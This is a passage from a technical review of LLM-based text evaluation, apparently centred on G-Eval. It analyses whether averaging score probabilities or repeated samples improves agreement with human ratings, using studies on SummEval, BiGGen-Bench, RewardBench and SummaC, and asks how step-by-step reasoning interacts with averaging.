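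The same formula can explain why tau rose for GPT-3.5 and fell for GPT-4. For GPT-3.5 on coherence, the implied accuracy of tie-breaking is 61% or 62% for any of the three shares of ties, about the same as for GPT-4. But the accuracy needed to raise tau-b is only 59% or 60%, because less is needed when an evaluator's single scores agree less with people.

### When people tie the summaries too

Averaging can also separate summaries that people rated equally. Suppose people rate three summaries 5, 5 and 3, and the evaluator gives them 4, 4 and 2. Tau-b is 1.00. If the averaged scores are 4.1, 3.9 and 2.0, tau-b drops to 0.82 and Spearman's rho to 0.87, although no pair is in the wrong order. Tau-b drops because any gap between the evaluator's scores for the first two summaries, however small, increases its denominator.

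This should hurt averaging most where people tie most often. GPT-4's results fit that fairly well:

| Quality | Pairs tied by people | Change in GPT-4's tau, published version | Change, May version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 67% | −0.034 | −0.034 |
| Fluency | 53% | −0.018 | −0.030 |
| Relevance | 13% | −0.011 | −0.011 |
| Coherence | 10% | −0.015 | −0.015 |

Consistency was also the only quality on which GPT-3.5's tau fell. But its tau for fluency rose, so ties in the human ratings can't be the whole explanation.

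Whether this part of the fall is an artefact depends on what the scores are for. If they are used to pick the best of 16 summaries, giving two equally good ones 4.95 and 4.90 does no harm. But anyone who reads every gap as a difference in quality would be misled, and the tau-b penalty is justified for that use.

Deutsch and colleagues propose a remedy called tie calibration. It treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, which is chosen to give the best pairwise accuracy. A tie counts as correct only when people also tied the pair. In the three-summary example, a threshold of 0.3 restores the tie between 4.1 and 3.9 and makes all three pairs correct. In the four-summary example, leaving the averages alone works best and gets five of six pairs right, compared with three for the whole numbers.

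The rank of GEMBA with GPT-4 depended heavily on how agreement with human raters was measured. Deutsch and colleagues compared 18 metrics on English-to-German translation, including a dummy metric that tied every pair. GEMBA came first by tau-b, 15th by a version of tau that counts a metric's ties as errors, and 6th by pairwise accuracy after tie calibration.

Tie calibration would be a fairer test of G-Eval's averages than tau-b, but neither version of the G-Eval paper includes it. One limitation of the method is that Deutsch and colleagues choose the threshold on the same data they use for the comparison, and for Chinese-to-English translation the best threshold from one year did not carry over to the next. Another is that a threshold can make scores of 1 and 2 tie, and 2 and 3 tie, but not 1 and 3.

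### Articles that drop out of the average

Single scores may have another advantage on both measures, because Zhong's code skips any article for which the correlation is undefined. The correlation is undefined when all 16 summaries of an article get the same score, and an evaluator that gives only whole numbers could easily give them all a 5 for consistency. Averaged scores would rarely be identical for all 16, so the article would stay in the calculation, and its summaries would probably be hard to rank.

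Deutsch and colleagues found that this can reverse a comparison. MaTESe, a translation metric that produces many ties, had a tau-b of 0.281, ahead of Metric-X at 0.270. But MaTESe's figure covered only 773 source segments, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On those 773 segments, Metric-X scored 0.296.

Liu and colleagues do not report how many articles remained in each calculation. If the calculations with single scores left out more articles than those with averaged scores, and the missing articles were the hard ones, the true gain in Spearman's rho would be larger than reported. Part of the fall in tau would then come from comparing different articles.

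### How much weight can a gain of 0.02 bear?

Neither version of the paper gives a significance test or a margin of error for the effect of averaging. A rough calculation gives some idea. With 16 summaries per article and a true correlation of about 0.53, the standard error of one article's correlation is about

$$\frac{1 - 0.53^2}{\sqrt{15}} \approx 0.19$$

so the standard error of an average over 100 articles is about 0.019. The difference between averaged and single scores should be more precise than that, because both face the same articles and the same human ratings. If their article-by-article correlations are themselves correlated at 0.8 to 0.9, the standard error of the difference is about 0.008 to 0.012.

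By that standard, GPT-4's gain of 0.036 on relevance is probably real, and its gain of 0.022 on coherence is borderline. Its gains of 0.006 on consistency and 0.001 on fluency are too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-3.5's gains of 0.058 to 0.085 on coherence, fluency and relevance are probably too large to be due to chance.

These standard errors cover only the luck of which articles are in the collection. They don't cover mistakes in the data or the calculations, which Chiang and Lee's attempt to reproduce the results suggests are not negligible. These are their results for all four qualities:

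| Kendall's tau, GPT-4 with averaging | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper | 0.457 | 0.425 | 0.455 | 0.433 |
| Recalculated by Chiang and Lee | 0.463 | 0.419 | 0.457 | 0.409 |

Three of the four figures are close, but the one for relevance differs by 0.024, about twice the fall in tau that the paper reports for averaging on that quality. Chiang and Lee did not recalculate the results for single scores, so their work can't confirm or correct the comparison between single and averaged scores.

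Microsoft did not test single scores either, but its results for two variants of one GPT-4 release give a sense of how much other details matter. The variants are named for the amount of text they accept, and both used the same prompts:

| Spearman's rho | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 8k variant | 0.514 | 0.522 | 0.540 | 0.490 | 0.516 |
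| GPT-4, 32k variant | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.499 | 0.492 | 0.496 |

The averages differ by 0.020, as much as averaging gained with GPT-4 on the more favourable recomputation. (Microsoft also lists a result for the 8k variant with the original prompts. All five of its numbers are identical to those in the May 2023 paper, which came out before that June release of GPT-4, so Microsoft probably copied them.)

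The small gain from averaging could be reliable despite the gap between the variants, because averaged and single scores from the same answers would share most of the variation between runs. But the gap means that a user could lose the whole benefit by switching to another variant of the same model.

Other choices in the experiment mattered more than averaging. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised the recomputed average Spearman correlation by about 0.13. Replacing a bare request for a score from 1 to 5 with G-Eval's full prompt raised it by about 0.07. With GPT-4's single scores, the average correlation was 0.519, compared with 0.474 for UniEval, so G-Eval beat the best earlier metric in the comparison without averaging.

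## Do averaged scores agree better with people in later tests?

Averaged scores agree better with people in most later tests, usually by a modest amount. The original experiment left it unclear whether averaging helped GPT-4, because Spearman's rho rose by about 0.02 while Kendall's tau fell. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 compared single scores with combined ones, using other evaluators and often far more data.

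An averaged score can agree with people better than a single score for three reasons. It separates texts that would otherwise tie. It is less affected by chance than one sampled answer. It also avoids greedy decoding, which reports the most probable score even when another is almost as probable. Most comparisons don't separate these effects, so interpreting a result depends on exactly which scoring methods the study compared.

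### Five samples on BiGGen-Bench

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran the most direct test. They had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B rate responses from BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark with nine kinds of open-ended task, such as instruction following and tool use. The scale was 1 to 5, and the prompt included a reference answer and a description of each score. They drew five scores for each response and combined them by majority vote, median or mean. These are the correlations with human scores:

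| Evaluator | Greedy decoding | Vote | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, feedback before the score | 0.635 | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.666 |
| GPT-4o, score only | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.651 | 0.664 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, feedback before the score | 0.593 | 0.625 | 0.624 | 0.641 |

They repeated the test without the scoring criteria, without the reference answer, and without either. Including the original test, the mean had the highest correlation in all 12 conditions. The vote usually beat greedy decoding too, but it was slightly worse for Llama without the criteria (0.519 against 0.524).

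The vote and the mean use the same five answers, so they differ mostly because the mean allows finer grades. The mean is also a little steadier, since changing one answer by a point moves it by only 0.2 but can move a close vote by a whole point. Averaged over the 12 conditions, the vote was 0.016 better than greedy decoding, and the mean was 0.021 better than the vote. Slightly more than half of the total gain therefore came from averaging the five answers instead of taking a vote.

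The vote's lead over greedy decoding is odd in the score-only condition, because greedy decoding prints the most probable score and a vote of five is a noisy way of finding that same score. Yet the vote was better in all four versions of the prompt. The noise may help, as in the rounding model described earlier. If GPT-4o gives one response a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, greedy decoding always prints 3, but a vote of five comes out as 4 about 32% of the time. For a second response, whose probability of a 4 is only 0.1, the vote comes out as 4 about 1% of the time. The vote therefore reflects some of the difference between the two responses.

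### Larger gains where repeated answers disagree

Yamauchi and colleagues also measured how well the five scores for a response agreed with each other, using Krippendorff's alpha. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In two of the three setups, averaging helped more when alpha was lower:

| Prompt includes | GPT-4o, score only: alpha | Gain of mean over greedy | Llama-3.1-70B: alpha | Gain of mean over greedy |
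|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.912 | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.048 |
| Criteria only | 0.910 | 0.029 | 0.824 | 0.030 |
| Reference answer only | 0.818 | 0.063 | 0.807 | 0.031 |
| Neither | 0.833 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.073 |

For both models, the lower a prompt's alpha, the larger the gain. GPT-4o with written feedback shows no such pattern, but its alpha varied little between prompts, from 0.896 to 0.921.

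The paper does not report how well a single random answer would have done, but the same figures can be used for a rough estimate. Suppose alpha is roughly the share of the variation in single scores that comes from real differences between responses. By the earlier formula for sampling error, one random answer from GPT-4o with feedback would then have a correlation of about 0.641, and one from Llama about 0.589. Greedy decoding had correlations of 0.635 and 0.593. So it seems to have been about as good as picking one answer at random, although it looks more reliable than it is because it gives the same score every time.

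### How much of the gain comes from ties?

Wang and colleagues computed the mode and the mean from the same token probabilities, so in their score-only tests neither contains sampling noise. They used pairs of chatbot replies in which one reply is known to be preferred. RewardBench supplied 2,985 pairs, and MT-Bench supplied 1,132 on which all the human judges agreed. They measured pairwise accuracy, with half credit for a tie.

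The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases. The cases combine four models, three ways of asking, prompts with and without reasoning, and five sets of pairs (MT-Bench and the four categories of RewardBench).

A third of those cases are weak evidence about averaging grades. In them, the evaluator saw two replies and named the better one. Wang and colleagues asked twice, swapping the order, because models often favour whichever reply comes first. For the mode, they compared the two printed verdicts and counted a disagreement as a tie, while for the mean they averaged the probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner. In a separate test that also let the evaluator declare a tie, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with the mode rose from 56.7% to 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities across the two orders before taking the mode. The mean scored 73.2%, so nearly all of its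 advantage came from combining the orders before choosing a verdict.

The cases closest to G-Eval are those in which the evaluator scored each reply separately, on a scale of 1 to 9. The table gives the accuracy without reasoning. It includes a rounded mean, which is the mean moved to the nearest whole number:

| Evaluator and data | Mode | Rounded mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0% | 85.2% | 88.0% |
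| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5% | 80.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 72.2% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 71.9% | 75.0% | 81.5% |

The rounded mean reflects the whole score distribution, as the mean does, but it can take only nine values, like the mode. Comparing it with both separates the effect of averaging from the effect of keeping the decimals. In all four rows, keeping the decimals gives the larger improvement. For GPT-4o on MT-Bench, the rounded mean is no better than the mode.

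Ties account for almost the whole gain on RewardBench. GPT-4o's modes tied in 17% of pairs, and the mean ordered 72% of those pairs correctly. A tie already earns half credit, so breaking them adds

$$0.17 \times (0.72 - 0.50) = 0.037$$

or 3.7 of the 4.0 points that GPT-4o gained. For Llama, 35% of pairs tied and the mean got 69% of them right, which gives about 6.7 of its 7.1 points. This matches what Wang and colleagues found on the remaining pairs, where the mode and the mean were about equally accurate.

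The distinctions that the mean adds are less reliable than those the mode already makes. From the same figures, GPT-4o was right on about 91% of the pairs where its modes differed, while its means were right on 72% of the pairs where its modes tied. That 72% is still better than the 60% to 64% estimated earlier for GPT-4's coherence scores on SummEval. The task may be easier, since one reply in each pair is supposed to be better, while many SummEval summaries are close in quality.

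Breaking ties raises pairwise accuracy with half credit more easily than it raises Kendall's tau-b, which fell in the G-Eval experiment. If we treat the RewardBench pairs as one set and assume that the means never tie, averaging would still raise tau-b, from about 0.75 to 0.76 for GPT-4o and from 0.55 to 0.59 for Llama.

### A longer scale does not replace averaging

A user who wants fewer ties might simply ask for a score from 1 to 99. Wang and colleagues tried this on RewardBench, again without reasoning:

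| Evaluator and rule | Ties, 1 to 9 | Ties, 1 to 99 | Accuracy, 1 to 9 | Accuracy, 1 to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, mode | 17% | 20% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o, rounded mean | 16% | 3% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o, mean | – | – | 88.0% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mode | 35% | 24% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rounded mean | 26% | 7% | 75.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mean | – | – | 79.3% | 79.3% |

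When GPT-4o had eleven times as many scores to choose from, its modes tied slightly more often and became less accurate. This would be expected if the model kept returning to the same few round numbers, as GPT-4 did when scoring summaries out of 100. Llama's modes tied less often but did not become more accurate.

The rounded mean did benefit from the longer scale, and on 1 to 99 it was almost as accurate as the exact mean. Someone who needs whole-number scores can therefore keep most of the benefit of averaging by rounding the mean, if the scale is long enough.

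Other summaries of the score distribution work about as well as the mean. One is the chance that a random score for one reply is higher than a random score for the other, minus the chance of the reverse. With GPT-4o on the 9-point scale, this method was 87.8% accurate, compared with 88.0% for the mean. A version of the mean that lowers a reply's score when its distribution has a long lower tail reached 88.4%. All three methods rarely produce a tie.

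### When there are few ties to break

If averaging helps mainly by breaking ties, it should do little for an evaluator that seldom produces them. Two results from Wang and colleagues fit this prediction.

When GPT-4o scored both replies in a single prompt, without reasoning, using the mean raised its accuracy only from 87.4% to 87.6% on RewardBench and from 86.5% to 86.8% on MT-Bench. Neither difference was statistically significant. The three smaller models gained 1.6 to 2.1 points on RewardBench with both replies in one prompt, compared with 7.1 to 9.4 points when they scored the replies separately. An evaluator that sees both replies can give them different scores to show which is better, so it probably ties less often.

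The other result comes from asking GPT-4o to sort a whole list of replies from best to worst, which leaves no ties. Across two prompts and three datasets, using the probabilities raised accuracy once and lowered it five times, never by more than 0.9 points. On one of the datasets, the "correct" preferences came from GPT-4o itself, so that dataset doesn't measure agreement with people. The probabilities did give a better indication of how confident each preference should be, and the squared error fell in all six comparisons.

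### Small open models

Liu, James and colleagues also compared averaged scores with the most probable score, using the same 30 combinations of dataset and small open model as in their test of scales. The averaged score had the higher Spearman correlation with human ratings in most valid runs. They left out runs with an undefined correlation, which probably favours the most probable score, as it may have done in the G-Eval experiment.

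They also trained a small program to combine the scores of six such models, and varied what it received from each. These are average Spearman correlations over ten combinations of dataset and scale:

| Input from each model | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|
| Most probable score | 0.263 |
| Averaged score | 0.310 |
| Both | 0.367 |
| Scores plus summaries of the probabilities, such as confidence | 0.378 |

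Averaging each model's score before combining the six models raised the correlation by 0.047. Both versions combined the same six models, so this gain is separate from any benefit of combining them.

Giving the program both scores raised it further, by 0.057. The average must therefore leave out something useful, such as whether the evaluator put all its probability on 2 or split it evenly between 1 and 3. However, the program must be trained on human ratings, which an ordinary G-Eval user may not have.

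### Research articles and stated percentages

Thelwall and Yang (2025) ran another test in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*. They had GPT-4o mini rate 96,800 journal articles from their titles and abstracts. British universities had submitted these articles to the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that grades work from 1 to 4 stars.

The organizers destroyed the assessors' grades for individual articles, so Thelwall and Yang compared the model's scores with the average grade of the department that submitted each article. An average doesn't distinguish between articles from the same department, which makes all the correlations lower than they would be with individual grades. This affects every scoring method, so comparing the methods is still informative.

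They tested several ways of getting a score:

- The standard prompt from earlier work lets the model discuss the article before scoring it, and the scores from repeated runs are averaged.
- A shorter prompt asks for the score alone. They used either the printed score or an average weighted by token probability.
- A third prompt asks the model to state how likely each grade is, as percentages, which they then used as weights.

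With the short prompt, the printed scores did worse than the standard method, but scores weighted by token probability did slightly better. The weighted scores had the highest correlation in 24 of the 34 fields, and those 24 contain 98% of the articles. In the arts and humanities they came first in only three of ten fields, though the samples there were often small (classics had 55 articles). The standard method already averages repeated scores, so weighting improves on a single printed score by more than this small lead.

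Asking the model for percentages substantially lowered the correlation. More than half of the answers gave the same percentages: 10% for one star, 20% for two, 40% for three and 30% for four. These answers all average 2.9, so at least a quarter of all pairs of answers would tie. For the articles that received these percentages, over 90% of the scores the model actually gave were three stars, compared with the 40% it had stated. The percentages a model writes can be quite different from the probabilities with which it picks a score, and an average calculated from inaccurate percentages is less reliable.

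In one example, the model gave three stars a probability of 0.997 and two stars 0.003, for an average of 2.997. Five sampled answers for that article would all be three stars 98% of the time. Averaging with token probabilities can therefore rank articles that would tie if scored from a few samples.

The averages still vary somewhat between identical requests. For another article, Thelwall and Yang sent the same request five times and got averages of 3.10, 3.18, 3.08, 3.18 and 3.08. Differences of a few thousandths between articles may therefore be mostly noise, so averaging over several calls can be worthwhile even when token probabilities are available.

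### Repeating a yes-or-no judgment

Repeated judgments don't produce finer grades when there are only two possible verdicts and the user reports the more common one. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tested this setup on SummaC, a collection of summaries that people have labelled as factually consistent or inconsistent with their source. Three open models judged every summary three times. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing gives 50%.

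| Evaluator | No sampling | One run, on average | Vote over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.4% | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 69.3% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.2% | 79.4% | 80.6% |

Reducing sampling noise by taking a vote over three runs instead of using one added 1.2 to 2.5 points. If each run had made its mistakes independently, the gains would have been much larger, and the vote would have reached roughly 64%, 78% and 89%. The runs must often have made the same mistakes.

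Turning sampling off (greedy decoding) scored 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than an average run with sampling. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it hurts performance, but the evidence is weak. Llama's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a difference of 0.7 could easily be chance. As on BiGGen-Bench, greedy decoding looks about as good as one random answer, and the benefit comes from combining several answers.

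### The results side by side

| Study | Evaluator | Measure | Single or voted score | Combined score | Main reasons for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamauchi and colleagues | GPT-4o | correlation | 0.635 (greedy) | 0.666 (mean of 5) | all three |
| Yamauchi and colleagues | GPT-4o | correlation | 0.647 (vote of 5) | 0.666 (mean of 5) | finer grades |
| Yamauchi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | correlation | 0.593 (greedy) | 0.641 (mean of 5) | all three |
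| Yamauchi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | correlation | 0.625 (vote of 5) | 0.641 (mean of 5) | finer grades |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | pairwise accuracy | 84.0% (mode) | 88.0% (mean) | ties |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | pairwise accuracy | 72.2% (mode) | 79.3% (mean) | ties |
| Liu, James and colleagues | six small models together | Spearman's rho | 0.263 (mode) | 0.310 (mean) | finer grades |
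| Thelwall and Yang | GPT-4o mini | Spearman's rho | printed score | higher with token weights | finer grades, less noise |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Llama-3.1-70B | balanced accuracy | 59.1% (one run) | 61.4% (vote of 3) | less noise |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen3-32B | balanced accuracy | 79.4% (one run) | 80.6% (vote of 3) | less noise |

The sizes of the gains cannot be compared across studies because the studies use different measures of agreement. For example, a gain of 4 points in pairwise accuracy does not correspond to any fixed gain in correlation.

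The best-supported explanation is that averaging helps by breaking ties. This holds for a large closed model and for small open ones, and the gain nearly disappears for GPT-4o in the tests where ties should be rare. Averaging also helps by reducing noise, particularly when an evaluator is often inconsistent. There is little evidence that greedy decoding does harm apart from producing ties.

### Do stronger evaluators gain less?

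Measured in points, they mostly do. These are the results that Wang and colleagues report for all four of their evaluators when scoring replies separately and without reasoning. The columns on errors show what share of the missing accuracy averaging recovered:

| Evaluator | RewardBench, mode | Gain from the mean | Share of errors removed | MT-Bench, mode | Gain from the mean | Share of errors removed |
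|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 4.0 | 25% | 80.5% | 2.7 | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 7.1 | 26% | 71.9% | 9.6 | 34% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 9.2 | 27% | 73.5% | 8.1 | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 9.4 | 25% | 66.2% | 7.8 | 23% |

On RewardBench, averaging removed about a quarter of every model's errors. GPT-4o gained less than half as much as Mistral, but it also started with less than half as many errors. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o gained less than Mistral both in total and as a share of its initial errors.

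Stronger models also tended to gain less in the other studies. On BiGGen-Bench, with the full prompt and written feedback, GPT-4o gained 0.031 over greedy decoding and Llama-3.1-70B gained 0.048. In the SummaC test, Qwen3-32B was the most accurate evaluator and gained the least, though the vote removed about 6% of its errors, the same share as for Llama. Lukasik and colleagues also measured smaller gains with larger PaLM 2 models.

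Stronger evaluators tend to give more consistent answers, so averaging has less noise to remove. On SummaC, Qwen3-32B had an alpha of 0.79 across its three runs, against 0.33 for Llama. But consistency also depends on the task. When Haldar and Hockenmaier had Qwen3-32B compare chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, it gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. Even a strong evaluator can therefore benefit from repeated runs on a task where its verdicts vary.

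None of these five studies compares averaged and single scores from a leading model of 2026. With a model such as GPT-6 Astra, users can only average scores from repeated answers with reasoning. The closest evidence for this comes from GPT-4o with written feedback on BiGGen-Bench and the two reasoning models on SummaC. In those tests, combining three to five answers added about 0.03 to the correlation, or 1 to 3 points of accuracy. A newer model that rarely changes its score would probably gain less. A user can check this by scoring a few dozen texts five times each. If nearly all the repeated scores are identical, averaging a few of them will add little.

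## Does step-by-step reasoning help, or does it work against averaging?

Reasoning about each text can make an evaluator agree more with human raters. It works against averaging only when the score comes from a single written analysis, because that analysis largely determines the score before the evaluator gives it. G-Eval's evaluation steps are written once per criterion rather than for each text, and they have made no consistent difference to agreement.

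### Do the evaluation steps help?

Liu and colleagues tested the reasoning steps by removing them from GPT-4's prompts for SummEval. The average Spearman correlation they reported fell from 0.514 to 0.500. The 0.514 was faulty, and the recomputed May 2023 average is 0.523, so the steps may have added 0.023 instead of 0.014. The fluency comparison is doubtful because the released fluency answers came from a prompt without steps.

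Chiang and Lee repeated the test with ChatGPT, a weaker model, on both SummEval and Topical-Chat. ChatGPT gave only a score, and they averaged 20 samples for each text:

| Quality | Pearson's r, no steps | Pearson's r, steps | Kendall's tau, no steps | Kendall's tau, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval: coherence | 0.344 | 0.450 | 0.248 | 0.359 |
| SummEval: consistency | 0.328 | 0.370 | 0.185 | 0.286 |
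| SummEval: fluency | 0.361 | 0.319 | 0.177 | 0.203 |
| SummEval: relevance | 0.353 | 0.403 | 0.248 | 0.327 |
| Topical-Chat: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.331 | 0.358 |
| Topical-Chat: coherence | 0.443 | 0.468 | 0.404 | 0.391 |
| Topical-Chat: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.549 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Topical-Chat: groundedness | 0.358 | 0.311 | 0.582 | 0.566 |

On SummEval, the reasoning steps significantly raised Pearson's r for coherence, consistency and relevance, and significantly lowered it for fluency. Kendall's tau rose for all four. The results differ partly because only the Pearson figures are pooled across articles.

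On Topical-Chat, the reasoning steps changed Pearson's r for naturalness, coherence and engagingness only slightly, and the changes were not statistically significant. Chiang and Lee describe the loss on groundedness as drastic, but it depends on how the ratings are pooled. When they computed Pearson's r within each dialogue context instead, the steps raised it slightly, from 0.666 to 0.685.

The steps may do little because, as Chiang and Lee observed, they often just restate the instructions. That doesn't explain the gains on SummEval, which were fairly large for ChatGPT. Restating the instructions may help a weaker model more than GPT-4, but neither experiment tests this.

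Another possibility is that G-Eval's scores are sensitive to almost any change in the prompt. Chiang and Lee added text telling ChatGPT to act as a human annotator and, separately, text telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless. With G-Eval's prompt, the correlation for coherence was 0.308 with the first text and 0.325 with the second, compared with 0.450 in the main experiment. Some of that drop may come from using five samples instead of 20. Still, text with no information about coherence seems to have affected the correlation about as much as the evaluation steps did.

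Instructions written once can contain new information if the model writes them from texts that people have already rated. In AutoCalibrate, the method introduced in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 sees a few texts with expert scores and drafts criteria that would explain those scores. It repeats this with different examples, and a program keeps the drafts that produce scores agreeing best with the experts' scores. GPT-4 then revises those drafts using texts on which its scores differ widely from the experts'.

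These are the average correlations on SummEval:

| GPT-4 evaluator | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria, one score | 0.493 | 0.443 |
| G-Eval, average of 20 scores (as printed) | 0.514 | 0.418 |
| AutoCalibrate criteria, one score | 0.529 | 0.474 |

GPT-4 did almost as well with no criteria as with G-Eval's full prompt and 20 samples. With a single score per summary, AutoCalibrate's criteria raised both correlations. On NewsRoom, another collection of rated summaries, they raised Spearman's rho from 0.578 to 0.638, or to 0.614 without the revision stage.

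The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the expert scores, because the baseline had no criteria. An ordinary definition written by a person might have produced some of the gain.

### An analysis before the score, or an explanation after it

Chiang and Lee also compared four ways of asking ChatGPT for its answer. All four prompts left out the evaluation steps:

- "score only", as in G-Eval
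- "free text", which asks how good the text is on the scale and does not restrict the answer
- "rate-explain", which asks for a score and then an explanation
- "analyze-rate", which asks for an analysis and then a score.

The table gives Pearson's r for each SummEval quality, followed by the averages of both measures over the four qualities:

| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average r | Average tau |
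|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.347 | 0.215 |
| Free text | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 | 0.434 | 0.294 |
| Rate-explain | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.498 | 0.358 |
| Analyze-rate | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 | 0.524 | 0.356 |

Analyze-rate did much better than score only, but this is weaker evidence for reasoning than it seems, because rate-explain produced 85% of the same gain in average r and all of the gain in tau. A language model computes each token from the tokens before it, so rate-explain's explanations, which come after the scores, can't affect them.

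The request for an explanation can still affect the score, because it is in the prompt. Chiang and Lee suggest that it makes ChatGPT favour scores that are easier to explain, and that these tend to be closer to human ratings, but they did not test this. The wording of the request matters even without any reasoning. ChatGPT mostly replied with a bare number to both the free-text prompt and the score-only prompt, yet the average r was 0.434 for the free-text prompt and 0.347 for the score-only prompt.

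Most of the large gap between score only and analyze-rate does not come from the written analysis. Comparing rate-explain with analyze-rate is a cleaner test of the analysis, which helped on coherence and consistency, hurt on relevance and made little difference on fluency. Chiang and Lee do not consider either prompt clearly better.

On Topical-Chat, rate-explain prompting beat score-only prompting on all four qualities, with the largest gap on groundedness (0.580 against 0.358). The analyze-rate results there are harder to trust because the same four Pearson correlations appear in both a table of pooled results and a table of results within each context, though the two calculations should give different numbers. At least one set is probably a copying error.

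Writing an analysis first can also lower agreement with human raters if the prompt's criteria are wrong. Chiang and Lee found that the correlation with human ratings fell significantly when they used analyze-rate with G-Eval's released fluency prompt, whose scale and criteria don't match. They think the analysis makes ChatGPT's scores follow the stated criteria more closely, which helps only if the human raters used the same criteria.

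### With good criteria, reasoning may add nothing

Yamauchi and colleagues found much less benefit from reasoning with GPT-4o on BiGGen-Bench. They compared direct scores with scores that followed written feedback, with and without the task-specific criteria and the reference answer. These are the correlations with human scores:

| Prompt includes | One score, direct | One score, after feedback | Mean of five, direct | Mean of five, after feedback |
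|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Criteria only | 0.612 | 0.614 | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.507 | 0.571 | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.378 | 0.466 | 0.422 | 0.487 |

When the prompt included the criteria, feedback changed the correlation by no more than 0.003, whether or not there was a reference answer. Without the criteria, it raised the correlation of single scores by 0.064 or 0.088, probably because GPT-4o then has to work out what a good response would be, and writing feedback lets it do so.

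Averaging provided some of the same benefit with less output, since a direct score takes a few tokens and feedback can run to a paragraph or more. With only a reference answer, the mean of five direct scores had a correlation of 0.570, compared with 0.571 for a single score after feedback. With neither the criteria nor the reference answer, though, a single score after feedback (0.466) was clearly better than the mean of five direct scores (0.422).

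Two differences could explain why Chiang and Lee saw a much larger improvement over a score-only prompt. ChatGPT is a weaker evaluator than GPT-4o, and SummEval's short definitions give less detail about what each score means than BiGGen-Bench's task-specific criteria do. Much of their improvement also came from rewording the request.

### A single analysis narrows the score distribution

Averaging relies on the model spreading probability over several scores, and written reasoning reduces that spread. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score RewardBench replies on a scale of 1 to 9, the standard deviation of its score distribution averaged about 0.8 points without reasoning and about 0.3 points when it wrote an analysis first (0.103 and 0.039 as fractions of the scale).

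Two invented distributions show what this does to the mean:

| Score | Without reasoning | After one analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Mode | 7 | 7 |
| Mean | 7.40 | 7.10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.86 | 0.30 |

The mode is 7 in both columns, but the mean is much closer to 7 after the analysis. If the analysis ends by calling the reply "good, with one minor omission", most of the probability falls on whichever score fits those words. The probabilities then mainly show how well each score fits that analysis, and no longer show that a different analysis might have led to an 8.

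Wang and colleagues found that reasoning often lowered accuracy. The exception was pairwise ranking, in which the evaluator picks the better of two replies. Reasoning made the smaller models more accurate at this task. The verdict has few possible values, so narrowing the distribution loses less detail, and a small model may gain more from working through the comparison.

However, their comparison put reasoning at a disadvantage. They used greedy decoding to write one analysis for each item and then read the probabilities of the scores that could follow it. These probabilities cover only the scores the evaluator might give after that analysis, whereas without reasoning they cover every score it might give. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test averaging over many analyses.

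### Averaging over many analyses

The spread that one analysis hides can reappear when the evaluator writes several. Let $S$ be the score and $Z$ the analysis written before it. The variance of the score then splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(S) = E[\text{Var}(S \mid Z)] + \text{Var}(E[S \mid Z])$$

The spread in scores has two parts. The first is the spread that remains once the evaluator has written an analysis, averaged over the analyses it might write. The second is how much the average score varies from one analysis to another. Token probabilities read after a single analysis show only the first part.

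Suppose a reply contains an error that 60% of the evaluator's analyses mention. After those, the evaluator gives a 4 with probability 0.95 and a 5 with probability 0.05, for a mean of 4.05. The other 40% miss the error and lead to a 7 with probability 0.95 and a 6 with probability 0.05, for a mean of 6.95. The average over all analyses is

$$0.6 \times 4.05 + 0.4 \times 6.95 = 5.21$$

The token probabilities after a single analysis give a score of either 4.05 or 6.95. Either score looks very certain, because about 98% of the variance here comes from differences between analyses, which a single analysis can't show.

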